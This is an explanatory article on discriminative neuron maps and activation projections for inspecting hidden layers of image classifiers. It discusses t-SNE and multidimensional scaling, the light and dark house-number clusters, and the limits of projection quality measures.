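# Discriminative neuron maps and their combination with activation projections

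## A layer's activations and the two ways to map them

A discriminative neuron map is a picture of one layer of an artificial neural network. Each point is a neuron, one of the layer's computing units. Neurons that respond similarly to a set of inputs lie near each other, and each neuron's colour shows which class of input (the digit 3, say, or trucks) it best distinguishes from all the others. An activation projection instead has one point per input image, and images that produce similar responses in the layer lie close together. The two pictures are used together to study what a layer encodes about its inputs and which of its neurons encode it.

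The map comes from four computer scientists at the universities of Groningen, Campinas and São Paulo. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues presented both pictures as feedback for network designers. Designers can measure how often a network is right, but they can learn little from that figure about why it makes mistakes or what to change.

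### Neurons, layers and training

A network that classifies images takes in an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, and puts out one number per class. Layers of neurons lie in between. In the plainest design, the multilayer perceptron, a neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. For the hidden layers, meaning those between input and output, the founding study uses a function that replaces negative sums by zero:

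$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_k w_{j,k}\,a'_k\Big)$$

Here $a'_k$ is the output of neuron $k$ in the previous layer, $w_{j,k}$ is the weight on it, and $b_j$ is the bias. The result, $a_j$, is neuron $j$'s activation for that image. The output layer converts its sums into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the largest number is the network's prediction.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them using images whose class is already known. For each batch of images, an algorithm computes a loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low number. It then calculates which direction each weight should move to reduce the loss, and moves it a small step that way. A full pass through the training images is an epoch. The class labels affect training only through the loss at the output, so nobody assigns a role to each hidden neuron, and its role has to be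 found out after training.

The activations of a hidden layer are also a new description of the image. A photograph stored as 3,072 numbers might become 1,000 numbers, and the later layers receive only those. Both maps start from this description.

### One table, compared by rows or by columns

An activation matrix records the output of every neuron in one layer of a trained network for a set of images. It has one row per image (or, more generally, per observation) and one column per neuron. A small invented example has four images and three neurons.

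| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 in thick strokes | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| A 3 in thin strokes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| An 8 in thick strokes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| An 8 in thin strokes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An activation projection maps the images by treating each row as the coordinates of a point. The two 3s are 0.46 apart, as are the two 8s, while every 3 is more than 1.5 from every 8. The map would therefore show two pairs of points, one for each digit.

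A neuron projection compares the columns and maps neurons by how their outputs correlate. Neuron 2 always outputs exactly twice what neuron 1 does, so the two are perfectly correlated. Neuron 3 follows the thickness of the stroke and has zero correlation with either. The projection would therefore put neurons 1 and 2 on the same spot and neuron 3 well away from them. Correlation ignores how large a neuron's outputs are in general, but straight-line distance does not, and by that measure column 1 is nearer to column 3 (0.95) than to column 2 (1.21).

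The table does not contain the class labels, and neither layout uses them. They are used only to colour the points, so if points of one colour end up together, the layout method did not group them by class. A neuron's position also depends on which images are in the table. Without the two thin-stroke images, neuron 3 outputs 0.5 for every image, which leaves no variation to correlate with anything.

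### Flattening the table into a picture

A real row has hundreds of numbers rather than three, and no flat layout can preserve all the distances between such points. Projection methods differ in what they preserve. The founding study uses t-SNE to lay out images and multidimensional scaling to lay out neurons.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives priority to near neighbours. Rauber (2017), in *Visual Analytics Applied to Image Analysis*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the steps. The algorithm turns the distances from each point into probabilities, high for close points and falling off quickly, with the fall-off tuned so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours whether it lies in a crowded region or an empty one. It defines a similar set of probabilities for the points on the page, then shifts those points little by little until the two sets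 agree as well as they can. The measure of disagreement is lopsided: pulling true neighbours apart costs a great deal, while getting a large distance wrong costs little. A reader of a t-SNE picture can therefore put some trust in who is next to whom, and much less in how wide the gap is between two distant groups.

Multidimensional scaling, in the absolute metric form used here, tries to keep every pairwise distance. With $d_{ij}$ for the dissimilarity between items $i$ and $j$ in the data and $r_{ij}$ for their distance on the page, it looks for the layout that minimises

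$$\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - r_{ij})^2$$

The method weights an error of a given size equally whether the two items are close or far apart. The overall arrangement is therefore more meaningful than in a t-SNE plot, though fine local detail can be less accurate. Rauber notes that many versions of the method also accept dissimilarities that are not strictly distances. This is convenient when starting from a table of correlations.

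The founding study uses the neighbourhood hit to measure how well the classes separate in a picture. This is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the picture that belong to its own class, averaged over all points. A point with five neighbours of its own class scores 83%. Ten equally common classes would score about 10% if their points were scattered at random and 100% if the classes were perfectly separated.

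The neighbourhood hit measures how mixed the classes are on the page, so it is a measure of projection quality, as Rauber and colleagues describe it, only in a limited sense. Other error measures test whether the page is faithful to the original distances. The score also depends on how the classes are defined. In the thesis, Rauber projected training images from Corel, a collection of 1,000 images of ten kinds, using only ten image measurements chosen because they separate dinosaur drawings from everything else. The neighbourhood hit was 28.68% with all ten classes, but 100% when the images in the same layout were divided into just two classes, dinosaurs and the rest.

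### From measured features to neurons

Mapping the columns of a table as well as its rows is an older idea than its use on neural networks. In *Brushing Dimensions*, Turkay, Filzmoser and Hauser (2011) criticized visualization research for concentrating on the items in a dataset and neglecting its dimensions, the quantities recorded for each item. They proposed two linked spaces, one for items and one for dimensions. Their example uses a table of 506 records on housing in the Boston area, with 14 quantities per record. One scatterplot shows the records, and another shows the quantities as points placed by mean and standard deviation. When the analyst selects a group of records, the software recomputes those statistics, and the points move for quantities that depend on the selection. The analyst can then project the records again using only the quantities that hardly moved.

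Earlier work had already placed dimensions by similarity. Turkay and colleagues credit Yang and others with a display that laid out dimensions by multidimensional scaling, although it showed the items only inside the symbols for the dimensions and an analyst could not work with both together. *Dimension Projection Matrix/Tree* (Yuan, Ren and colleagues, 2013) presented a tool for exploring correlation among data points and among dimensions at the same time. It was meant for finding clusters that appear when only some of the dimensions are considered, rather than for classification.

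*Interactive Image Feature Selection Aided by Dimensionality Reduction* (Rauber, da Silva and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool for finding a small set of features that classifies images about as well as a large one. A feature here is a quantity computed from an image by a hand-written formula, such as average brightness. The tool has five linked views, but it maps only the images and shows the features in a list and in a bar chart ranked by usefulness. On 753 photographs of skin lesions, reducing the features from 346 to 16 lowered the accuracy of a random forest, the best of the four classifiers tested, only from 0.82 to 0.81.

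A later version of the tool, described in the thesis, adds the missing map. It places each feature by its correlation with the others, using multidimensional scaling, and colours it by how well it separates chosen classes. This is already most of a neuron map, except that the points are features rather than neurons. Rauber tried it on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features, of which only 20 carry any information. The 20 features with the best scores nearly all fell close together, even though the layout did not use the scores. Rauber removed the one that lay apart, and none of three classifiers lost accuracy on the 668 test cases. But he points out that useful features need not be related, because one may matter by supplying information the others lack. An isolated neuron may be useful for the same reason.

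An activation, like a feature, is a number computed from an image, so a neuron map can be built by replacing features with neurons and the feature table with the activation matrix. Rauber and colleagues did most of their exploration of networks with an extension of the 2015 tool. They acknowledge that other researchers had already projected hidden activations, mostly to illustrate that a model worked, and claim novelty for the map of neurons. Many features of the skin-lesion images have meaningful names, which the analyst can read by hovering over a point. A neuron has only a number, such as 460, so the analyst has to go back to the images to learn what it responds to.

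### The datasets and networks of the founding study

The study uses three standard image datasets, each with ten classes. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, SVHN has colour images of digits from house numbers, and CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of objects such as cars and trucks. The test sets contain 10,000 images for MNIST, 26,000 for SVHN and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

They trained a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network on each. The perceptron has four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The convolutional network's early layers slide small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. It has four convolutional layers, then a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons (3,136 for MNIST) and a last hidden layer of 512. The study's pictures show only the fully connected layers of this network.

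| Test accuracy | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 98.52% | 77.38% | 52.91% |
| Convolutional network | 99.62% | 93.76% | 79.19% |
| Best published result cited | 99.79% | 98.08% | 91.78% |

The spread is useful because readers can compare pictures of a network that hardly ever fails with pictures of one that is wrong almost half the time. It is still a narrow base for general conclusions. Utrecht University's project page, also titled *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, advertises the techniques as suitable for any architecture and dataset, whereas the paper limits its conclusions to the networks and datasets it presents. The paper's position is safer because a method may run on any network without being equally informative about all of them.

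Most of the pictures use a random sample of 2,000 test images to keep the plots legible, with the same sample used throughout for a given dataset. Accuracy on the sample can differ slightly from the accuracy in the table. For example, the perceptron gets 99.15% on the MNIST sample. With 2,000 images, the activation matrix for the last hidden layer of the convolutional network has 2,000 rows and 512 columns. The activation projection has 2,000 points, each placed according to the 512 values in its row. The neuron projection has 512 points, each placed according to the 2,000 values in its column.

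## What a projection of images shows about a layer

A reader first sees whether the ten colours in an activation projection form separate clusters or overlap. Rauber and colleagues drew such projections for all three datasets and gave a neighbourhood hit for each. The figures below are for test images.

| Dataset | What the points represent | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% |
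| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 67% |
| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% |

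Training raised the neighborhood hit on both digit datasets. On SVHN, the classes also separated better in the perceptron's last hidden layer than in its first. Both layers have 1,000 neurons, so size does not explain the difference. Rauber and colleagues saw the same improvement between layers in most of the networks they trained. On MNIST, the classes were already well separated in the first hidden layer, and the later layers mainly made each cluster tighter.

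The overlaps are informative too. On CIFAR-10, most of the convolutional network's mistakes lie in the middle of the picture, where the colours mix. Points inside a cluster of another colour are often hard images, such as a 3 that resembles a 5, or a car that looks like the trucks around it. On a sample of SVHN training images, the convolutional network misclassified only two, one of which had the wrong label. A list of errors would have included those two images, but not the two 7s that the network classified correctly and that sit beside the cluster of 1s. Rauber and colleagues suspect overfitting here, meaning that the network gets these training images right in a way that will not carry over to similar new ones. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a few points.

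Across datasets, the hit is a poor guide to accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network has a hit of 53.43% and classifies 78.7% of the sample correctly, while the SVHN perceptron has a higher hit, 67%, but a slightly lower accuracy, 77.38%. The output layer only needs a weighted sum of activations that is highest for the right class, and such a sum can exist even when an image's nearest neighbours belong to other classes and the classes look thoroughly mixed. *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design* (Rauber, Falcão and Telea, 2017) gives an extreme example with two parallel flat sheets of points in ten dimensions, one sheet per class, separated by a gap smaller than the usual distance between neighbours on the same sheet. A linear classifier got every test case right because a flat boundary fits in the gap. A nearest-neighbour classifier got 51.20% right, which is about chance, and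 the t-SNE picture showed no separation between the classes.

### Classes that were visible before training

In the projection of the last hidden layer of the untrained MNIST network in the table, the digit classes are about as distinct as in a projection of the raw pixels. This contradicts the hypothesis, which Rauber and colleagues considered reasonable, that the network's random weights would scramble the digits.

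The untrained layer probably keeps similar images close together because two images with nearly the same pixels give a neuron nearly the same weighted sum, whatever the weights are. MNIST digits of one class already resemble each other pixel by pixel, so they largely remain neighbours after four layers of random sums. These layers blur the neighbourhoods somewhat, though, which would account for the drop from 89.12% to 83.78%.

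So classes that are visible in a projection need not have been learned. Someone who saw only the projection of the trained network might credit the network with the whole 98.36%, but training added 14.58 percentage points to the score with random weights, and the result is only 9.24 points above the score for raw pixels. For the SVHN perceptron, training added about 46 points. House numbers vary in colour, brightness and surroundings, which presumably affect pixel similarity more than the digit does. Using the untrained network as a baseline takes little computation, and it is hard to assess a claim about what a layer has learned without it.

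Projections of training images can also make a network look better than it is. The hit for the SVHN perceptron's last hidden layer is 71.43% on training images and 67% on test images, and for the convolutional network it is 93.83% and 85.02%. The study of visual aids contains a clearer example, from photographs of skin lesions. Using the training labels to pick 20 of 369 features raised the hit on the training images from 64.87% to 72.38%, but on the test images only from 62.35% to 62.55%.

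### Two clusters for each house-number digit

The best-known finding from the activation projections is that each SVHN class seems to form two clusters, which are clearer in the convolutional network's last hidden layer than in the perceptron's. Rauber and colleagues selected points, looked at the corresponding images, and found that one cluster in each pair holds dark digits on light backgrounds and the other holds light digits on dark backgrounds. They knew of no earlier work that reported this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

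Accuracy figures could not have shown this, because the labels do not record whether a digit is light or dark. The neighbourhood hit would not have shown it either, since a class split into two tight clusters can still score 100% when each point's six nearest neighbours lie in its own cluster.

Once the clusters are interpreted, they can also help explain individual mistakes. The convolutional network misclassified one image of a 9, whose point lies near the cluster of dark 2s on light backgrounds. The image has a dark border to the right of the digit, and Rauber and colleagues suggest that the border and the digit together could pass for a malformed 2. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the mistake. Painting over the border and running the image through the network again would test it directly.

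### What the edge filter removed

Rauber and colleagues went on to test a practical consequence. If a layer represents light and dark versions of a digit differently, and the difference has nothing to do with which digit it is, then removing it from the images ought to make classification easier. They converted each image to greyscale, blurred it slightly and applied the Sobel operator, which estimates how fast the brightness changes at each pixel in the horizontal direction ($G_x$) and the vertical direction ($G_y$). The new image records only the size of the change:

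$$G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$$

Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of both changes and leaves $G$ unchanged. A light 3 on a dark background and its negative therefore become the same picture, with bright outlines on black.

They then trained both kinds of network on the filtered images. The perceptron classified 1,030 more test images correctly, an increase of 3.96 percentage points in accuracy, and the convolutional network classified 169 more, an increase of 0.65 points. The neighbourhood hits rose by 9.06 and 1.43 points, respectively. In the new projections, the classes no longer formed pairs of clusters.

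The pairs disappeared when the filter removed the images' distinction between light and dark, which is good evidence that this distinction produced them. If the split within the classes were an artifact of t-SNE, there would be little reason for it to vanish after filtering. The evidence is not complete, since the filter removed other things as well, but it agrees with what the researchers saw in the images. The disappearance is also nearly inevitable, because no layer can represent a property that the filter has deleted from the input.

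The rise in accuracy is much harder to interpret. The filter discards colour, absolute brightness and slow changes in lighting across the image, and the blur suppresses fine noise. The outlines also give the perceptron edges that it would otherwise have to learn to detect from scratch, because it has no sliding filters. Rauber and colleagues use this to explain why the convolutional network gained so little, since its early layers already perform similar operations. But this explanation also weakens the link between the perceptron's gain and the two clusters, because ready-made edges might have helped just as much on a dataset where every digit was dark. Rauber and colleagues also mention that local contrast normalization, an earlier form of preprocessing, sometimes helped on SVHN, and nobody had justified it by the difference between light and dark digits.

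The split does not by itself indicate bad classification. It is clearest in the convolutional network, which is by far the more accurate of the two. A class can occupy two regions of a layer and still be classified correctly, as long as both regions give the correct output the highest sum.

Narrower experiments could separate these explanations. One would invert only the light-on-dark images, leave colour contrast, texture and noise alone, and retrain. Another would use greyscale images without the edge filter, a control missing from the paper's main text. Training each network several times would also help, because the paper gives a single accuracy for each, and the gain of 0.65 points could be partly due to lucky starting weights. The experiment supports the claim that the clusters reflect light and dark digits, and it shows that the picture led to a useful preprocessing step. It does not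 establish that the step worked for the reason it was introduced.

### How t-SNE makes clusters

Even the modest claim depends on an inference from page to layer: the picture shows two clusters, so the layer holds two groups of images. The obvious objection is that t-SNE can produce clusters, break them up or exaggerate them. How serious this is depends on the formula that t-SNE uses to turn distances in the layer into probabilities:

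$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between images $i$ and $j$, computed from their rows in the activation matrix. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probabilities fall with distance from image $i$. The user chooses the effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts each width to match it.

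Adding the same amount $C$ to every squared distance multiplies every exponential in the formula's numerator and denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The probabilities therefore don't change, and neither do the possible layouts. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) base their main result in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* on this property.

They measure how strongly data cluster with the silhouette score. For one point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

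$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the average over all points runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning hardly any separation. In the invented table of four images and three neurons, the thick 3 lies 0.46 from the other 3 and on average 1.92 from the two 8s, so it scores 0.76. Add 100 to every squared distance and the two averages become 10.01 and 10.18. The score falls to 0.02. By any ordinary standard the 3s and 8s now barely differ, and yet t-SNE, at the same perplexity, would draw the same picture.

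Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset and any grouping with a defined silhouette score, another dataset has identical t-SNE layouts but a score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original. A t-SNE plot can therefore show perfectly separated clusters when the data have almost no separation. They built such a counterpart for a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 numbers per cell, and the two plots were hard to tell apart.

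However, the impostor keeps the order of the distances, so if image A was closer to B than to C before, it still is. Here t-SNE exaggerates the strength of a grouping, but the ranking of neighbours behind it is real.

Something like an added constant can also arise on its own. Suppose that a few neurons in a layer respond to the digit and hundreds of others vary from image to image for unrelated reasons. The unrelated variation adds about the same amount to the squared distance between any two images. Bergam and colleagues saw this effect when they sampled points from two clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances between points became more and more alike, but the t-SNE picture hardly changed. They acknowledge that this property may sometimes be an advantage, since it filters out noise that would hide a weak but real pattern. This helps when the question is whether a layer contains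 any trace of a distinction, but the picture doesn't show how sharp that distinction is.

They also showed that when all distances in the data are nearly equal, changing them by one percent or less can produce a completely different layout. Adding a single point can have a similar effect. With 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, t-SNE drew two clusters, but adding one point at the overall mean destroyed them, because it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. The researchers chose that point to disrupt the layout, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary photographs.

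### Perplexity and the random start

Perplexity affects which clusters appear in a t-SNE picture. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, drew 500 points at random from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2 the picture showed dramatic clumps, though the data had none, and at perplexity 30 the points spread out fairly evenly. The inventors of t-SNE suggested perplexities between 5 and 50.

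The widths $\sigma_i$ also even out density, so t-SNE expands tight groups and contracts loose ones. In another of the essay's examples, two clusters came out about the same size even though one was ten times as dispersed as the other. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. In an example with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this spacing fairly well, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested did.

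This matters for SVHN, where the sample of 2,000 images has about 200 per digit on average, and so about 100 in each half of a class. At any usual perplexity, nearly all of an image's effective neighbours can come from its own half. The layout then has little information about how the halves relate, so a reader cannot tell from it whether light 3s resemble dark 3s more than light 5s.

The random starting positions can affect the final layout because t-SNE stops where no small step improves it, and that point can differ between starts. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at perplexity 2 on points that trace a single closed loop, knotted in three dimensions. Two runs produced a circle, and the other three broke the loop where the data had no gap. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same result. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that some of the stranded points in their pictures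 might not be stranded in a run with a different start.

An analyst can guard against this by repeating the layout with new starting positions and several perplexities, and keeping only the patterns that recur. This removes patterns that depend on a particular start, but *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that some projections are extremely stable from run to run even though they overfit noise.

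*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. Strong clusters in a layer should therefore appear in the projection, but the projection can also show clusters that are weak in the layer.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) sorted the uses of t-SNE and UMAP, a newer technique that also favours near neighbours, along similar lines. From earlier benchmarks and user studies, they concluded that t-SNE suits finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not comparing distances between clusters, cluster densities or the separation of classes. It shows well enough how far classes mix, but tends to exaggerate the distance between them. Of the 136 visual analysis papers they reviewed, 75 used t-SNE, often for the unsuitable tasks, and 44% of all 136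 gave no reason for their choice of method. Nearly all the studies they looked at left out settings such as perplexity.

On this view, the founding study's conclusions are fairly reliable when they are based on the neighbourhood hit, which measures mixing, and less reliable when they are based on the width of a gap.

Researchers disagree about using t-SNE to find outliers. Bergam and colleagues call it the wrong tool for this, and they proved a limit on how far from the rest it can place any single point. In records of 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with everyone else. Principal component analysis, a linear method that shows the data along the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the fraudulent users apart. The disagreement seems to involve two kinds of outlier. A 3 that lands among the 5s has unusual neighbours, and t-SNE preserves neighbours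 fairly well. But t-SNE also has to put an image unlike anything else in the sample next to something, and may place it in a cluster where it looks ordinary.

### Whether a quality score settles the matter

Rauber and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They advise assessing every projection with existing quality measures, discarding it or its poor parts if it does badly, and relying on its patterns if it does well. They add that their main findings, including the light and dark clusters, are extremely unlikely to be artefacts.

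The advice is sensible, but it can't be followed using the neighbourhood hit, the only score in the main text, because that score ignores the distances in the layer. A layout that ignored the activations and sorted the images by label would score 100%, while a perfectly faithful layout of a layer that mixes its classes would score badly. The 20.94% for the untrained SVHN network may be an example of the second case.

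Trustworthiness and continuity are closer to what the advice requires, because they compare the page with the layer and make no use of labels. Trustworthiness falls when points that are neighbours on the page are not neighbours in the layer. For $n$ images and neighbourhoods of size $k$ (less than half of $n$), it is

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \big(r(i,j) - k\big)$$

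The set $U_k(i)$ contains the false neighbours of image $i$, which are among its $k$ nearest images on the page but not among its $k$ nearest in the layer. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the closest image to $i$ in the layer, 2 if it is the next closest, and so on, so a false neighbour lowers the score more if it is farther from $i$ in the layer. Continuity has the same formula with page and layer exchanged. It falls when images that are close in the layer end up far apart on the page, as happens when a layout splits a group in two. Both scores reach 1 when there are no such errors.

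A torn group would thus lower continuity, and a false merger would lower trustworthiness. These averages can still hide large errors, though. With 2,000 images and six neighbours, trustworthiness is still 0.92 if every image has exactly one false neighbour whose true rank is 1,006th, about halfway down the list. Anyone interpreting a single stranded point should look at the errors for that point instead of the overall score.

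The result about added constants reveals a deeper limitation of trustworthiness and continuity, which depend only on the order of the distances. The impostor datasets have the same order and the same projection as the originals, so they get exactly the same scores, however faint their clusters are. A high score is therefore evidence about which points are near each other, but not about how wide the gap between two clusters is. The claim that patterns in a high-quality projection are really there needs qualifying to that extent.

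The most convincing support for the light and dark clusters, more so than the quality scores, is that they match a visible property of the images. The match recurs across the digits, and t-SNE received information about that property only through the activations. Clusters that t-SNE formed from noise would not show this pattern. It remains unknown how large the difference between the light and dark images is in the layer. Rauber and colleagues also illustrate the match with example images and do not report how many images in each cluster fit the description.

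### Checks on the activations themselves

The simplest way to avoid distortion from t-SNE is to compute the neighbourhood hit directly from the activation matrix. For each image, one can find the six nearest rows among all 2,000, using all 512 activations, and count how many have the same class. If the resulting hit is close to the one measured in the projection, the layout has not altered the mixing of classes much. The same calculation would make the comparison between SVHN's first and last hidden layers more reliable, since each figure currently includes whatever distortion t-SNE introduced for that layer.

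Bergam and colleagues judged the strength of a grouping from a table of all the distances between points, with members of each group listed together, and from a dendrogram, a tree that joins the closest points first and then merges ever larger groups. In their example, the t-SNE pictures of real cells and impostor cells hardly differed, but the distance table showed much weaker separation for the impostor cells. The silhouette score summarizes such a comparison in one number.

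*Projections as Visual Aids* points out that the silhouette score can be low for a class that forms several compact clusters, even when the classes are clearly separate. For SVHN, using ten groups, one per digit, would therefore penalize the pattern of interest, in which each digit splits into a light and a dark cluster. Using twenty groups, one for each digit in light and in dark, would measure that pattern. The analyst should label digits as light or dark from the images, because labeling them from clusters in the projection would make the test partly circular.

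Another check is to train a linear classifier to tell light digits from dark ones using the 512 activations, then test it on images it has not seen. Success would show that the layer carries this information, but not that the images form two separate groups, as the picture suggests. The classifier would also do well if contrast varied smoothly from very light to very dark digits. To check for two groups, one could plot the unseen images along the direction the classifier uses and look for two peaks with few images between them.

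### Linear projections and the Grand Tour

That last plot is a linear projection, which fails in a different way from t-SNE. Each neuron has a fixed arrow on the page, and an image's position is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the neuron's activation for that image. If one activation changes, the point moves along that neuron's arrow in proportion to the change, and no other point moves. A perpendicular projection, like a shadow cast straight onto a wall, can bring distant points together but can't push points further apart, so a gap in the view is a real gap between those images. But two groups that overlap in one view can be well apart in another.

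Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) deal with this in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* by showing many views in succession. The Grand Tour, a technique from the 1980s, slowly rotates the data in all their dimensions and projects them onto the screen, eventually showing every view. The viewer can also drag the arrows to set up a view.

Their examples show a weakness of t-SNE for comparing epochs in training. One of their MNIST networks learned most digits early but did not recognize the 1s until epoch 14 or the 7s until epoch 21. In a linear view of the ten outputs, the points for those digits visibly move at those epochs. In the t-SNE pictures all the points shift, and a viewer has to look closely to notice that only one class has changed. The network was stabilizing after epoch 30, yet t-SNE still gave quite different layouts for epochs 30, 31 and 32.

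Rauber and colleagues ran into the same problem when they followed images from layer to layer. They found that t-SNE often moves whole clusters after small changes in the data, so they started every layout from the projection of the first layer. To follow training, they put the activations from all the epochs they compared into a single projection.

The linear view also gave more detail about errors. Li and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of clothing and looked at its outputs for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which it confused. The outputs formed a triangle with most points near its edges, which means that the network usually confused two of the classes and seldom all three. The outputs for pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which means that the network confused all three. t-SNE wrongly separated the three kinds of shoe, possibly because of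 an unsuitable setting.

Fixed arrows also give a new image a definite place. t-SNE arranges only the images it was given and has no rule for adding another. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, attribute misuse of such methods to the lack of a data-independent map, and propose extending a layout to the whole input space by considering what happens when one point is left out.

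Most of the Grand Tour examples use the ten outputs, where each direction stands for a class. A hidden layer of 512 neurons is much harder to tour. A random two-dimensional view preserves on average 2/512 of the squared distance between two images, about 0.4%, so an interesting view may take a very long time to appear. Choosing a view deliberately can mislead, because there are 512 activations and only about 200 images of a digit. However those images are divided into two groups, even at random, some direction almost always separates the groups. The separation might not hold for new images, so the linear classifier for light and dark digits needs to be tested on unseen images.

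Li and colleagues still consider non-linear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP better suited to clustering than linear ones, because they use the two dimensions of the page more freely. They suggest first reducing the layer to a handful of dimensions with a non-linear method, then displaying those dimensions with the Grand Tour. The first step could still exaggerate clusters, so an analyst would need to check any gap against the original activations.

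## Placing neurons by how alike they respond

A neuron projection starts from a distance between every two neurons in a layer. Rauber and colleagues define it as

$$d_{ij} = 1 - |r_{ij}|$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between the activations of neurons $i$ and $j$ over the chosen images. (In the earlier formula for multidimensional scaling, $r$ stood for distance on the page. From here on it stands for correlation.) With $a_{ki}$ for the activation of neuron $i$ on image $k$, and $\bar a_i$ for that neuron's mean over all the images,

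$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (a_{ki}-\bar a_i)(a_{kj}-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_{ki}-\bar a_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k (a_{kj}-\bar a_j)^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 if one neuron's output rises in a straight line with the other's, −1 if it falls in a straight line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. The distance therefore ranges from 0, for a perfect linear relation in either direction, to 1, for no linear trend.

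Biologists use the same formula to compare genes, with a gene's activity under many conditions in place of a neuron's activations for many images. *On triangle inequalities of correlation-based distances for gene expression profiles* calls the formula the most prominent of the measures commonly used for this purpose.

### Four neurons on six images

Suppose six images of digits differ in background brightness and stroke thickness, and a layer has four neurons.

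| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark background, thick strokes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dark background, thin strokes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium background, medium strokes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium background, medium strokes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bright background, thick strokes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Bright background, thin strokes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 follows brightness, neuron 2 follows darkness and neuron 3 follows thickness. Neuron 4 outputs the sum of neurons 1 and 3.

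Neuron 1 has a mean of 1, so its deviations from the mean are −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Neuron 4 has a mean of 2, so its deviations are 0, −2, 0, 0, 2, 0. The products of the paired deviations add up to 4, and the squares add up to 4 for neuron 1 and 8 for neuron 4. The correlation is therefore $4/\sqrt{4 \times 8} = 0.707$, and the distance is 0.293. The other pairs work the same way.

| Neurons | Correlation | Distance | Distance on the page |
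|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.707 | 0.293 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from multidimensional scaling. One simple algorithm starts from random positions and moves one neuron at a time. For each other neuron, it finds the point that lies in the chosen neuron's current direction from that neuron, but at exactly the right distance. It then moves the chosen neuron to the average of those points. No such move increases the total error. The algorithm stops when no move reduces the error, but the resulting layout may not be the best possible, so analysts usually run it from several starts and keep the best result. The picture's axes and orientation have no meaning.

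Here the best layout is a line, with neurons 1 and 2 on the same spot at one end, neuron 3 at the other and neuron 4 in between. Neuron 4 correlates equally strongly with all three, but it ends up nearer to neurons 1 and 2 because an error in its distance to their spot counts twice, once for each neuron.

### Why multidimensional scaling

Rauber and colleagues argue that preserving all the distances suits neurons better than preserving mainly the neighbourhoods, as t-SNE does. A good reason to agree is that t-SNE would give a neuron that correlates with no others about as many effective neighbours as a neuron in a large group, which would hide the difference between them.

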